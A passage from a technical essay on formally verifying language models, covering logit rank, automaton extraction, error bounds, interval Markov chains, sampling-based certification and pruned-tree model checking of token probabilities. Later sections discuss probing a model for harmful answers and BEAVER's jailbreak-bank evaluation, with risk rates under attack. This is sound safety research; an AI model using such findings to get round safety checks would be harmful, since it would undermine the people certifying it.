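If the complete table has rank d, then d numbers per history are enough to compute every later prediction.

In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) note that the corresponding table of probabilities, without the logarithm, does not have low rank for modern language models. Two randomly chosen histories have almost no likely continuations in common, so no row is close to a combination of other rows. A weighted automaton that computes probabilities would therefore need many states, because the number it needs is the rank of essentially that table.

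Copying shows how much the two ranks can differ. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. After 20 bits there are $2^{20}$ possible histories, each with a different continuation, so the table of probabilities has rank 1,048,576. With logits, 21 numbers can approximate this behaviour arbitrarily closely. Twenty store the bits and one stays constant. At each step of the repetition, the model gives the symbol that matches the stored bit a much larger logit.

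Nobody can fill in the complete table for a real model, so Golowich and colleagues sampled parts of it. They used four trained transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and Mamba-1.4b, a state space model, which is a type of recurrent model. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web pages. The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from different documents, so a typical entry is a prediction after two unrelated fragments joined together. For each future they kept only the 50 tokens with the highest probability after that future alone, which still leaves about five billion entries in the largest tables.

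In each table, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b on Wikipedia text and also slightly above ½ for most of the other trained models. It was 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training.

The difference between the trained and untrained models suggests that training produces this pattern, which doesn't follow from the transformer's architecture. The final layer limits the rank only for the part of the table where the future is empty. In the smallest GPT-2 model, for instance, that layer turns a vector of 768 numbers into logits, so this part has rank at most 768. The architecture sets no comparable limit for longer futures.

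Singular values are hard to interpret as prediction errors, so Golowich and colleagues also converted the entries of each low-rank approximation back into probabilities and measured their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model. For OLMo-7b, the divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and every approximation had a lower divergence than a baseline that ignores the history. Tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries gave similar curves.

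Another experiment tested the fit on new text. The researchers expressed the row for each of 50 Wikipedia excerpts as a linear combination of the rows for 40,000 other histories. They then generated 15 tokens using only the combined logits of those other histories. The resulting predictions were closer to OLMo-1b's than were those of an earlier checkpoint or of OLMo-1b with its context cut to five tokens. So the linear relationships hold for futures not used in the fitting, at least for 15 tokens.

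### What the exponent implies

If α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the table becomes. The required rank grows in proportion to the size of the table when α is below ½. The threshold is ½ because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squared singular values after the r-th, and the sum of $i^{-2\alpha}$ over all i is finite only if α is above ½.

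Golowich and colleagues therefore describe the rank needed for α above ½ as constant. However, the constant can be enormous. If the power law with α = 0.536 holds for every singular value of an infinite table, the share of the squared size that rank r leaves out is

$$\frac{\sum_{i>r} i^{-1.072}}{\sum_{i\ge 1} i^{-1.072}} \approx \frac{r^{-0.072}/0.072}{14.5},$$

and bringing this down to 10% takes a rank of about $4 \times 10^{13}$. This is a calculation from the published exponent, not a measurement. It is also very sensitive. With α = 0.55 the rank would be about six billion, and with α = 0.52 about $6 \times 10^{24}$. The published fit leaves out the largest singular value, and if that value lies well above the curve, the rank could be several orders of magnitude lower.

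An error of a few hundredths in α could therefore reverse the conclusion. The fitted exponent tended to fall slightly as the tables grew, and if it eventually fell below ½, no fixed rank would be enough.

The trained and untrained models differ less on tables of the size the researchers measured. With 10,000 rows, the same calculation gives a rank of about 2,600 for α = 0.536 and about 6,800 for α = 0.374. The contrast between constant and growing rank appears only when one extrapolates to larger tables.

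The divergence can fall steadily at ranks up to 500 even though a 10% squared error needs a rank in the trillions, because squared error counts every logit equally, while the divergence weights each token by its probability. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the approximation gives it one in a billion. The logit is off by 6.9, which adds about 48 to the squared error but only about 0.000006 to the divergence. The divergence is therefore the better guide for predicting ordinary text, but not for checking rare failures. The main measurements also leave out most rare tokens, since they cover only 50 tokens per future, although the results were similar with 200 tokens and with 50 chosen at random.

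### A linear recurrence with a softmax

If the logit rank is exactly d, the language model is equivalent to a simple recurrent model. Its state is a vector x of d numbers, and it generates text of a fixed length by repeating two operations:

$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t\, x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\; x_{t-1}.$$

The model draws the next token from the softmax of a linear function of the state, then multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on that token and the position. Weighted automata use the same kind of update, and only the softmax is new. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed nearly the same model in 2017, without the dependence on position, as a recurrent network that people could interpret.

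To construct the recurrence from the table, Golowich and colleagues choose d histories of each length whose rows span all the rows for that length. The state after any history is the list of d coefficients that express its row in terms of the chosen ones. Adding a token z to the chosen histories of length t gives histories of length t + 1, and the coefficients that express their rows in terms of the chosen rows for that length form the matrix for z. Conversely, a table computed by such a recurrence has rank at most d, because for any fixed future each logit is a linear function of the d numbers in the state.

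### Learning the recurrence from queries

Under a standard cryptographic assumption, sampled text alone is not enough to learn such a recurrence efficiently. A recurrence with a state of two numbers can generate random bits followed by a final bit that usually indicates whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can recover the subset from such examples.

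Queries remove this obstacle. Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner can learn a model of exact rank d in polynomial time if it can choose any prefix and obtain the logits for the next token. The algorithm resembles L*. It keeps a table of histories and futures for each length, and adds a row and a column whenever they raise the table's rank. Each successful search adds a dimension, much as a counterexample in L* adds a state, and there are at most d dimensions per length.

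Real models have only approximately low logit rank, which is the case that the follow-up treats. It measures the approximation by the average absolute error of the logits, with histories and futures that come mostly from the model's own text. If this error is small enough, the algorithm produces a sampler whose total variation distance from the original model over whole sequences is below a chosen bound ε. This is a much stronger result than a low divergence per token. The number of queries is polynomial as well, roughly

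$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^4\, |\Sigma|^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

for sequences of length T. The exponential cost that Agarwal and colleagues ran into is therefore avoidable in theory for models that satisfy the assumption.

The number of queries is polynomial but can still be too large to be practical. For 20 tokens of text, a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about $3 \times 10^{50}$ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

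The condition on the error is an even greater obstacle. The theorem requires an average error below about $d^{-9.5}$, with further factors for the length and the vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b on 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens each, and found that it falls only as $d^{-0.1}$. Doubling the rank reduces the measured error by about 7% but reduces the error the theorem allows by a factor of more than 700, so raising the rank widens the gap. They acknowledge the mismatch and list a better dependence on $d$ as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the guarantee doesn't apply to any language model they measured.

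The method can still be useful without its guarantee. A simplified version, applied to a small transformer trained on children's stories, produced a model of rank 4,000. The sentences it generates are mostly readable but can contain odd phrases, such as "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Why a model checker cannot use it yet

A low-rank recurrence can have many states. Consider a recurrence over {a, b} that stores a number x, starting at 0. Each symbol halves x, and each b then adds 1. The logit for b exceeds the logit for a by x. The state vector needs only two numbers, x and a constant 1. But after $n$ symbols x can have $2^n$ different values, each giving a different prediction, so no PDFA, which has a finite number of states, matches the recurrence exactly.

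A finite automaton with 1,024 states, one for each sequence of the last ten symbols, can closely approximate this recurrence, because everything before those symbols changes x by less than 0.002. The approximation works because each step halves existing differences in x. If each step multiplied them by 1.1 instead, a difference of 0.001 would grow to about 14 after 100 symbols.

For recurrences that imitate language models, nobody has shown that old differences shrink. Golowich and colleagues had a related problem generating text from the learned coefficients, because their best bound on the size of those coefficients grew exponentially with the length of the text. Their sampler avoids this by solving a linear program at every token, which recomputes the coefficients for all earlier positions. The resulting model may not be a recurrence of rank d, so it is even further from something that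 PRISM or Storm could read.

The error measurements are also the wrong kind for verification, because they are averages over documents or over text the model generated. A checker would need a bound that holds for the prompt in question and for every continuation that affects the property.

At a rank of 500, dividing the state space into cells, as Omlin and Giles did with recurrent networks, would again cause state explosion. Clustering would again rely on the assumption, which Kolen criticized, that nearby vectors behave alike.

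## Carrying a verdict from the extracted model to the transformer

A model checker's answer is exact for the extracted model, but for the transformer it can be off by as much as d, the total variation distance between the two models over whole sequences. Bounding d is hard because extraction methods control errors one token at a time, if at all, while a verdict usually concerns hundreds of tokens.

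### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that after every possible prefix, the next-token distributions of the two models are within ε of each other in total variation. Both models can then generate text at the same time using shared randomness. For example, to flip two coins with heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, we can draw one number uniformly between 0 and 1. The first coin is heads if the number is below 0.5, and the second is heads if it is below 0.6. The coins differ only if the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1.

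In the same way, as long as the two texts are identical, their next tokens can match with probability at least 1 − ε. After T tokens, the texts are still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and a property can come out differently only if the texts differ. So

$$d \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.10 for 100 tokens and 0.63 for 1,000. To keep d below 0.001 over 500 tokens, ε has to be about two in a million.

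Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound for Markov chains, including chains with infinitely many states, in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, and apply it to properties that cover a limited number of steps. They also prove that it is tight. Suppose the network gives a failure token probability ε at every step and the extracted model never produces that token. The probability of a failure within T steps is then $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$ for the network and zero for the extracted model. Errors of this kind matter most in a safety check, so we can't assume there that the bound is pessimistic.

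Requiring ε on every prefix is demanding. A weaker version adds up the average error at each position, where the average is over text that the network writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be summed in the same way, and Pinsker's inequality turns the sum into a bound on d:

$$d \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_t}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the average divergence at position t, in natural logarithms. For a fair coin modelled as landing heads 60% of the time, it is 0.0204 per toss. The bounds compare with the true distance as follows:

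| Tosses | True distance | Bound from ε = 0.1 | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.00 | above 1 |

Pinsker's inequality gives a much better bound in the middle row, because that bound grows with the square root of the length. But at a divergence of 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after 200 tokens and is useless from there on. If both models give exact probabilities for whole sequences, estimating d directly from samples is better than using either bound.

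The growth with length reflects a real limitation of the extracted model, not just a weakness of the mathematics. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when a class of models cannot represent its target, next-token prediction training produces a model that generates worse text as the length increases. A PDFA with a few thousand states cannot represent a transformer exactly, so this result applies to it.

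### Loops multiply the error

If runs eventually stop, d is at most ε times the average number of steps, because a run adds no error after it stops. This bound can be used for properties with an infinite horizon, even though the bound from ε over T steps tends to 1 as T grows.

In the retry example, a system finishes with probability 0.90, retries with 0.09 and fails with 0.01. Moving 0.005 of probability from finishing to failing raises the probability of eventual failure from 0.010/0.91 ≈ 0.011 to 0.015/0.91 ≈ 0.0165. The increase equals 0.005 times the average number of steps, which is 1/0.91 ≈ 1.1. The slower version retries with probability 0.89 and takes about nine steps on average, so the same shift raises its failure probability from about 0.09 to 0.136.

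Long runs make this much worse. Suppose that at each step a session ends well with probability 0.001, ends badly with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. It ends badly half the time. If the extracted model instead has a probability of 0.0019 for ending well and 0.0001 for ending badly at each step, the overall probability of a bad end in the model is 0.05. No transition probability is off by more than 0.0009, but the errors accumulate over a session that lasts 500 steps on average.

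### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval Markov chain represents the uncertainty by giving each transition a range instead of a single probability. Suppose that each probability in the retry example is known to within 0.005. The probability of finishing is then between 0.895 and 0.905, that of retrying between 0.085 and 0.095, and that of failing between 0.005 and 0.015. As *Parametric Verification* (2019) points out, choosing one probability restricts the others, because the probabilities of all transitions leaving a state must add up to 1. Here retrying and failing can't both be at the top of their ranges, because the total would be 1.005 even with finishing at its minimum.

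The checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities of eventual failure, 0.0055 and 0.0165. A limit of 0.02 therefore certainly holds and one of 0.005 certainly fails, but 0.01 is undecided because it lies between the two probabilities.

*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes two ways to read the ranges. Either the probabilities are fixed from the start, or they can take new values within their ranges at every step. Suppose a chain has a single state that writes "a" with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise writes "b". If p is fixed, the probability of writing "ab" is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If p can change between steps, it can be 0.6 for the first symbol and 0.4 for the second, and the maximum rises to 0.36.

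The second reading is the right one for a model extracted from a transformer. One state stands for many prefixes, each with its own next-token distribution, so the true probabilities change from visit to visit. Under this reading, the checker's bounds hold for the transformer if the ranges at each state contain the distribution for every prefix the state covers. Ranges that cover only the sampled prefixes don't guarantee this.

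Probability ranges that include zero cause a further difficulty, because the transition may not exist. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), checking complex temporal properties then resembles solving a game and needs a special kind of automaton. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a range estimated from counts starts at zero for any token that did not occur.

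### What data can guarantee about a learned chain

Such ranges usually come from counting. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to sample the system, compute a confidence interval for every transition, and check the resulting interval model. To be 95% confident in all the intervals together, one divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the transitions.

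The choice of confidence interval matters most for rare events. If a die shows no ones in five throws, Hoeffding's inequality, which most of the earlier work uses, gives an upper limit of 0.55 on the probability of a one, with 90% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible count, gives 0.45. After 1,000 throws without a one, the limits are 0.039 and 0.003 respectively. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for probabilities near 0 or 1. With this and other improvements, they reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100. They also refuse to use the "Chen bound", a rule for sample sizes, because they could not find a proof of it in the work it supposedly comes from.

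Even with the better interval, a large model needs a lot of data. A PDFA with 5,000 states and 60 symbols has up to 300,000 transitions. Showing that a given symbol has a probability below 0.001 in every state, with 95% confidence that all the intervals hold at once, requires about 16,300 visits to each state, even if the symbol never occurs. A transformer's softmax output gives the exact probabilities for any prefix, so they don't have to be estimated from counts. The uncertainty comes from merging prefixes, and counting visits doesn't show what happens after untried prefixes.

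Even if the system really is a Markov chain with known states, no finite amount of data can guarantee a small error on every property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes conditions on single runs. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.500 and the learned model has 0.501. Over the first 100 million tosses, the share of heads will almost certainly be above 50.05% in the model and below it for the real coin. If the model's error is smaller, the same problem arises over a larger number of tosses.

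A guarantee is possible for any one property chosen in advance, provided that we can tell from each run whether the property held, and for all properties up to a fixed horizon. Without a horizon, a guarantee for all "eventually" and "until" properties requires some prior knowledge, such as which transitions can occur, because missing a single rare transition can change the probability of eventually reaching a state from 1 to 0. If the transitions are unknown, Meggendorfer and colleagues assume a lower limit on the smallest transition probability, so that enough sampling would reveal every transition. For a softmax over 50,000 tokens, any such limit would be far too small to help.

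### Why not just sample the transformer?

Extracting a model may be pointless, because checking it against the transformer can take as many samples as testing the transformer directly. Suppose a developer wants to show that a transformer breaks a rule in fewer than one in a million answers. About three million sampled answers with no violations are enough for 95% confidence. The developer could instead extract a model and prove that it never breaks the rule, but the proof is useful only if the extracted model differs from the transformer on fewer than one in a million answers. Showing that also takes about three million samples, with no disagreements. This test is much less likely to succeed, because a single difference makes it fail, even one that has nothing to do with the rule.

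Checking a property on sampled runs is known as statistical model checking. For chains learned by counting, it often gives not just similar results but the same number. Suppose that 1,000 runs of the retry system contain 99 retries and end in 989 successes and 11 failures. The working state then has 1,099 outgoing moves, and the learned chain's probability of eventual failure is

$$\frac{11/1099}{1-99/1099} = \frac{11}{1000},$$

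which is the share of runs that failed. The same happens with any chain whose probabilities come from counting moves in complete runs, however one chooses the states, because every visit to a state in those runs is followed by an exit, except at the end. The system doesn't even have to be a Markov chain. For the probability of eventually failing from the start, the model checker adds nothing to a tally of failures.

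In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016), Wang, Sun and colleagues compared learning a probabilistic model with sampling on standard PRISM examples and random chains. They gave each method the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and sampling was significantly more accurate, though the learned chains did well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states. In a protocol for electing a leader, the true probability of success within L rounds rises in jumps as L increases. Sampling reproduced these jumps, but the learned chain smoothed them out. For very rare events, the learned chains gave a probability of zero, and sampling was ineffective too.

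Wang and colleagues found learning more useful for a water treatment plant, because nobody can restart a plant thousands of times to collect independent runs. That reason doesn't apply to a transformer, which anyone with access can restart from any prefix as often as they like.

### What an extracted model might still add

One argument for extraction is that a single model can answer many questions. But so can a file of saved answers. Checking 1,000 rules on the same samples, with 95% confidence in all the results together, takes

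$$\frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{10^{-6}} \approx 9.9 \text{ million}$$

clean samples, only about three times as many as for one rule. The rules have to be fixed before anyone looks at the answers. A bound on d also covers rules that someone invents afterwards, which is a real advantage, though perhaps not one worth the cost of extraction.

An extracted model can indicate where to look for violations even if it is inaccurate, as in property-directed verification of recurrent networks.

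For language models, the transformer's own activations can guide a search for harmful answers in place of an extracted model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Their direction for harm is the difference between the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt. The search favours partial answers that are likely and far along this direction. Whenever it finds a harmful answer, it adds that answer's exact probability to a total. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the guide is.

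The researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved that the probability of harm was at least $6 \times 10^{-7}$ in the best setting. Plain sampling found no harmful answer. The comparison favors the search, because the reported confidence intervals imply that sampling produced fewer than 100 answers per setting. The search also gives only a lower bound. Sampling put the probability below about 0.05 in the same setting, so the results neither prove nor refute that it is below one in a million.

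*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling instead of plain sampling. It steers the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them. An answer that the unsafe version produces 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where plain sampling would probably find no unsafe answers. But the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original produces, the estimate will probably be too low, and the samples won't show this. An extracted model could replace the unsafe version, but the estimate would have the same weakness.

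Wang and colleagues argue for learning a model partly because sampled runs are always finite, so they may not show whether an unbounded property holds. This matters for systems that run indefinitely. But a chatbot's answer ends at a stop token or a length limit, so each sampled answer can be checked in full against the property.

Nested properties are a more serious case for extraction. In PCTL one can write

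`P>=0.95 [ G P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ] ]`

which means that with probability at least 0.95, the system never gets into a position from which it fails with probability above 0.1. To test this by sampling, one has to estimate the failure probability at every point of every run. With 1,000 runs, 100 points per run and 300 continuations per point, that takes 30 million continuations. A model checker computes the answer on a chain directly.

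That answer is harder to carry back to the transformer than the answer for a simple property. If the failure probability in some state is 0.0999 in the extracted model and 0.1001 in the transformer, the inner condition holds in one and not the other, and the outer probability can jump from 1 to 0. A sensible precaution is to repeat the check with inner limits of 0.08 and 0.12 and accept the verdict only if both agree. This works only if the inner error is below 0.02 at every point that matters, and a small d measured from the start doesn't ensure that. A point the system reaches once in 10,000 runs can have completely wrong continuations and still add only 0.0001 to d.

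A verdict may not carry over even when two systems give every sequence the same probability. Bian and Abate give an example of two systems that both write "aab" or "aac", each with probability 0.5. One system chooses between b and c at the last step. The other chooses a step earlier, by moving to one of two states that both show an a. Their sequences have identical probabilities, so d is zero. But the property "after one step, the chance of b next is exactly 0.5" is certain to hold in the first system and never holds in the second. This can happen with chains built from clusters of hidden states, where several states may show the same symbol, but not with a PDFA, where the symbols so far determine the state.

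### Ordinary prompts and chosen prompts

Current certification of language models is mostly statistical. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual kind of specification, such as "the response is safe with probability at least 0.99" for prompts from a stated distribution. The certifier draws prompts independently from that distribution, counts the safe responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. This requires no extracted model, and the result is as reliable as the judgments of which responses are safe.

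The result is an average over the distribution, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from it. Suppose that a certain prompt makes up one in a billion of those typed by ordinary users, and that the model always breaks the rule on it. This prompt adds only $10^{-9}$ to the violation rate, so there could be 999 like it and the rate would still be below one in a million. An attacker needs only one of them, and a sample of three million random prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including any particular one.

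Sampling from a distribution of attacks is more informative, but mainly when it finds a high rate of risky prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts at random and computes guaranteed bounds for each one by exploring the model's possible outputs. Each prompt pairs an ordinary request with an instruction from a bank of known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. For a privacy task, at least 42% of these combinations were risky for each of the five models tested, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who picks ten combinations at random will get at least one risky one more than 99% of the time. A low rate would not rule out a successful attack, because an attacker can write a prompt that isn't in the bank.

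An extracted model could in principle cover every attacker, because a model checker can treat the user's tokens as free choices. The bound from ε still applies, because the attacker's next move is the same as long as the two texts are identical. But ε must then hold after every prefix an attacker might write, including gibberish that no test set contains. The extraction methods for transformers provide no such ε. Weiss and colleagues can guarantee their tolerance only for the prefixes in the observation table. A bound for all prefixes would have to come from reasoning about the transformer's weights, and such a proof might establish the property without an extracted model.

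## Model checking a transformer's own token probabilities

For a single prompt, we can bound the error without reasoning about the weights. The softmax gives exact next-token probabilities, so a program can unroll text generation into a Markov chain without learning an automaton or merging states. Each state is a prefix, meaning the text generated so far. Every state except the prompt has exactly one predecessor, so the chain is a tree with the prompt at its root.

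The transition probabilities in this tree contain no extraction error, but the full tree, like the Markov chain over a whole context window, is far too large to build. A program has to prune nearly all of it, and the guarantees the program can give depend on how it treats the probability of the pruned branches.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, an early tool of this kind, and tests it on six models. At each prefix, the tool keeps next tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches a limit α or it has kept k tokens. For example, if α is 0.9, k is 5 and the most likely tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.08, the tool keeps these three, which add up to 0.93, and sends the remaining 0.07 to a terminal state. It then repeats this for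 each prefix formed by adding a kept token, up to a fixed length.

This works only if a few tokens carry most of the probability. On 153 user-written prompts, the Gemma models' three most likely tokens had a combined probability above 0.9 on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total.

PCTL formulas can't refer to text directly, so a scoring function turns each prefix into a whole number. Gross and colleagues used scores for gendered words, sentiment, readability and similarity to a protected text. If the gender score is positive when the text leans male, the query `P=? [ F gender>0 ]` represents the probability that the text leans male at some point. The Storm model checker computes this probability.

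The table shows some of their results. The last column is calculated from α and the length L. If the tool keeps only a share α of the probability at each of L steps, it can discard up to $1-\alpha^L$ overall. It can discard even more if it reaches k tokens before it reaches α.

| Opening words | Model | Property | α | k | Tokens | States | Result | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
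| The player won because | Mistral-7B | leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 | 0.67 |
| The player won because | Mistral-7B | leans female | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 260,351 | 0.0030 | 0.67 |
| The player won because | Gemma-7B | leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 94 | 0.0000 | 0.67 |
| Lolita, light of my life, | Gemma-2B | similarity above 90 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Lolita, light of my life, | Gemma-7B | similarity above 90 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
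| The exam was | Gemma-7B | sentiment at least 30 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Our story | Gemma-2B | always readable | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 | 0.99 |

Gross and colleagues' conclusion that Mistral-7B has a male bias is reasonable as an estimate, but the true probability that its text leans male could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.7, and the range for leaning female is nearly as wide. They correctly present their results as exact for the pruned process. But they don't report how much probability the pruning removed, so readers can conclude much less about the models themselves.

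The zero for Gemma-7B can be misleading. Gross and colleagues note that the model produced no useful output for those opening words, so there was hardly any text in which to find a bias.

Even small changes to the prompt affected the results. In another experiment, which replaced "player" with a near-synonym, the probability of male-leaning text over three tokens was considerably higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock".

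The runs were also slow. For the male-leaning property, Mistral-7B took 23,023 seconds to encode and 25,020 seconds to build and check, about 13 hours in total for five tokens of text.

### Why the discarded probability must not be renormalised

LLMCHECKER keeps the probability of discarded tokens in separate terminal states. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling the kept tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, but decided against it to stay close to the model's own distribution. This choice matters more than they suggest in their brief discussion.

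Suppose the kept branches have a total probability of 0.8, and a failure occurs on kept branches with probability 0.08. Rescaling turns this into 0.08/0.8 = 0.10. The true probability of failure could be anywhere from 0.08, if the discarded branches never fail, to 0.28, if they always fail, so 0.10 is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The original 0.08 is a lower bound, provided the terminal states for discarded text don't count as failures.

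Rescaling is correct if the deployed system samples only from the kept tokens. But the verdict then applies only to that way of sampling, so anyone who can run the model with other settings can get text it doesn't cover.

### An interval that contains the true probability

Verification tools for other kinds of system already account for discarded probability. *STAMINA* (2019) describes a checker, built on PRISM, for systems with infinitely many states. The checker cuts off unlikely states, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a property holds, and explores more states if the bounds are too far apart. Spieker and colleagues do much the same for transformers.

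Their program expands the tree breadth-first and prunes it as it goes. It skips any token whose probability is below τ (0.5% by default), abandons a path once the product of its token probabilities falls below ρ (0.0001 by default), and stops every path at 20 tokens. A separate check abandons any prefix that breaks the structural rules of the output format, such as a manufacturing process chain that closes before it contains a process.

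Every path ends in one of four kinds of absorbing state, which the chain never leaves:

| Final state | What leads there |
|---|---|
| Success | the text is complete and well formed |
| Low probability | a token fell below τ or a path fell below ρ |
| Invalid | the prefix broke the format's rules |
| Truncated | the text reached 20 tokens without finishing |

The program does not rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens, so the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 1. It writes the chain in PRISM's input language, with labels for the final states and for any other property of the complete text, such as whether the operations are in a permitted order.

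Let K be the probability of reaching a success state that has the property of interest, and let D be the total probability of the other three outcomes. Spieker and colleagues prove that the transformer's true probability P satisfies

$$K \le P \le K + D.$$

To see why, suppose we trace one of the transformer's answers through the tree. If it finishes on a kept branch, we can check whether it has the property, but if it leaves the kept branches, we learn nothing more about it. K is the probability that an answer finishes on a kept branch and has the property, so P can't be lower than K. The only other answers that might have the property are the ones that left, and their total probability is D. P equals K if none of them has the property and K + D if all of them do.

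The lower bound holds for any part of the tree, however badly chosen, so Nazeri and colleagues could use an unreliable guide in their search for harmful answers. The upper bound must account for the rest of the tree.

For example, suppose a transformer's first token is "a" with probability 0.90, "b" with probability 0.096, or one of the tokens below τ with total probability 0.004. After "a", it stops with probability 0.98, and the other 0.02 is spread over tokens below τ. After "b", every continuation finishes on a kept branch. If only the answer "a" has the property, then K = 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 and D = 0.004 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.022. The true probability of the property is between 0.882 and 0.904, so it is certainly at least 0.88 and certainly less than 0.91, but whether it is at least 0.90 is undecided.

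If text that has broken the format can never become a valid answer, however it continues, the probability of the invalid outcome doesn't belong in D, so the upper bound can be a little lower.

PRISM does little in this procedure. The tree has no loops, so the probability of a labelled outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to it, and the program that builds the tree could add these up while building it. A model checker would be more useful for nested properties, but the theorem covers only properties of complete answers.

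### Manufacturing plans

The GPT-2 transformer that plans manufacturing steps has four layers, vectors of 64 numbers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Each part description consists of six features, such as geometry and tolerance, and there are only 7,840 possible parts. The model's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the possible parts. For each version, Spieker and colleagues built a chain for every part in the test set, for a total of 37,554 chains. They ran PRISM 262,878 times without a failure.

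They also checked a rule that training did not explicitly enforce. A plan must start with exactly one operation that gives the part its basic shape, followed by any number that remove material, and then any number that finish the surface. The last column of the table gives the share of parts for which K, the lower bound on the probability of writing a correctly ordered plan, is at least 0.90.

| Share of parts used in training | Exact match on test set | Average states | Success | Low probability | Parts certified at 0.90 |
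|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 100% |

Every version trained on at least 15% of parts has perfect test accuracy, while the certified probability of success rises from 0.907 at 15% to 0.974. Spieker and colleagues present this as a failure that accuracy doesn't reveal. However, accuracy measures greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, while the certified figure applies to sampling. The certified figure is also only a lower bound. The interval for the 15% version runs from 0.907 to 1, so that version might finish a valid plan every time.

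The same caution applies to the last column. The certified share rises with more training parts because the pruned probability shrinks, so the rise doesn't show that the model is learning the ordering rule. Even at 1%, only 0.3% of the kept probability breaks the rule, and from 10% upwards no kept plan breaks it. Spieker and colleagues call 30% the smallest training share at which ordering holds for at least 90% of parts, but more precisely it is the smallest of the eight shares at which their thresholds can prove this.

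They also varied the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before sampling. For the versions trained on 30% and 70%, at least 97% of parts remained certified up to a temperature of 1.0, and the share dropped sharply at 1.3. The plans may still be in order at 1.3, but the flatter distribution puts more tokens below τ, so the method can no longer prove that they are.

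The chains are more convincing when they contain a violation. For the 1% version, Spieker and colleagues used a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the most probable plan that breaks the rule. This plan starts by grinding a surface before any step has shaped the part, and it has a probability of 0.0035. Sampling can produce it, but greedy decoding never does.

They also use the certified probabilities to calculate how likely repeated sampling is to produce a plan in the right order. If one sampled plan is in order with probability $p$, at least one of ten is in order with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$. For the 1% version at a temperature of 0.5, this is 1.00 to two decimal places, averaged over parts. A program can check the order of a finished plan, so drawing ten and keeping one in the right order is a practical way to compensate for a poorly trained model.

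### What zero violations certify

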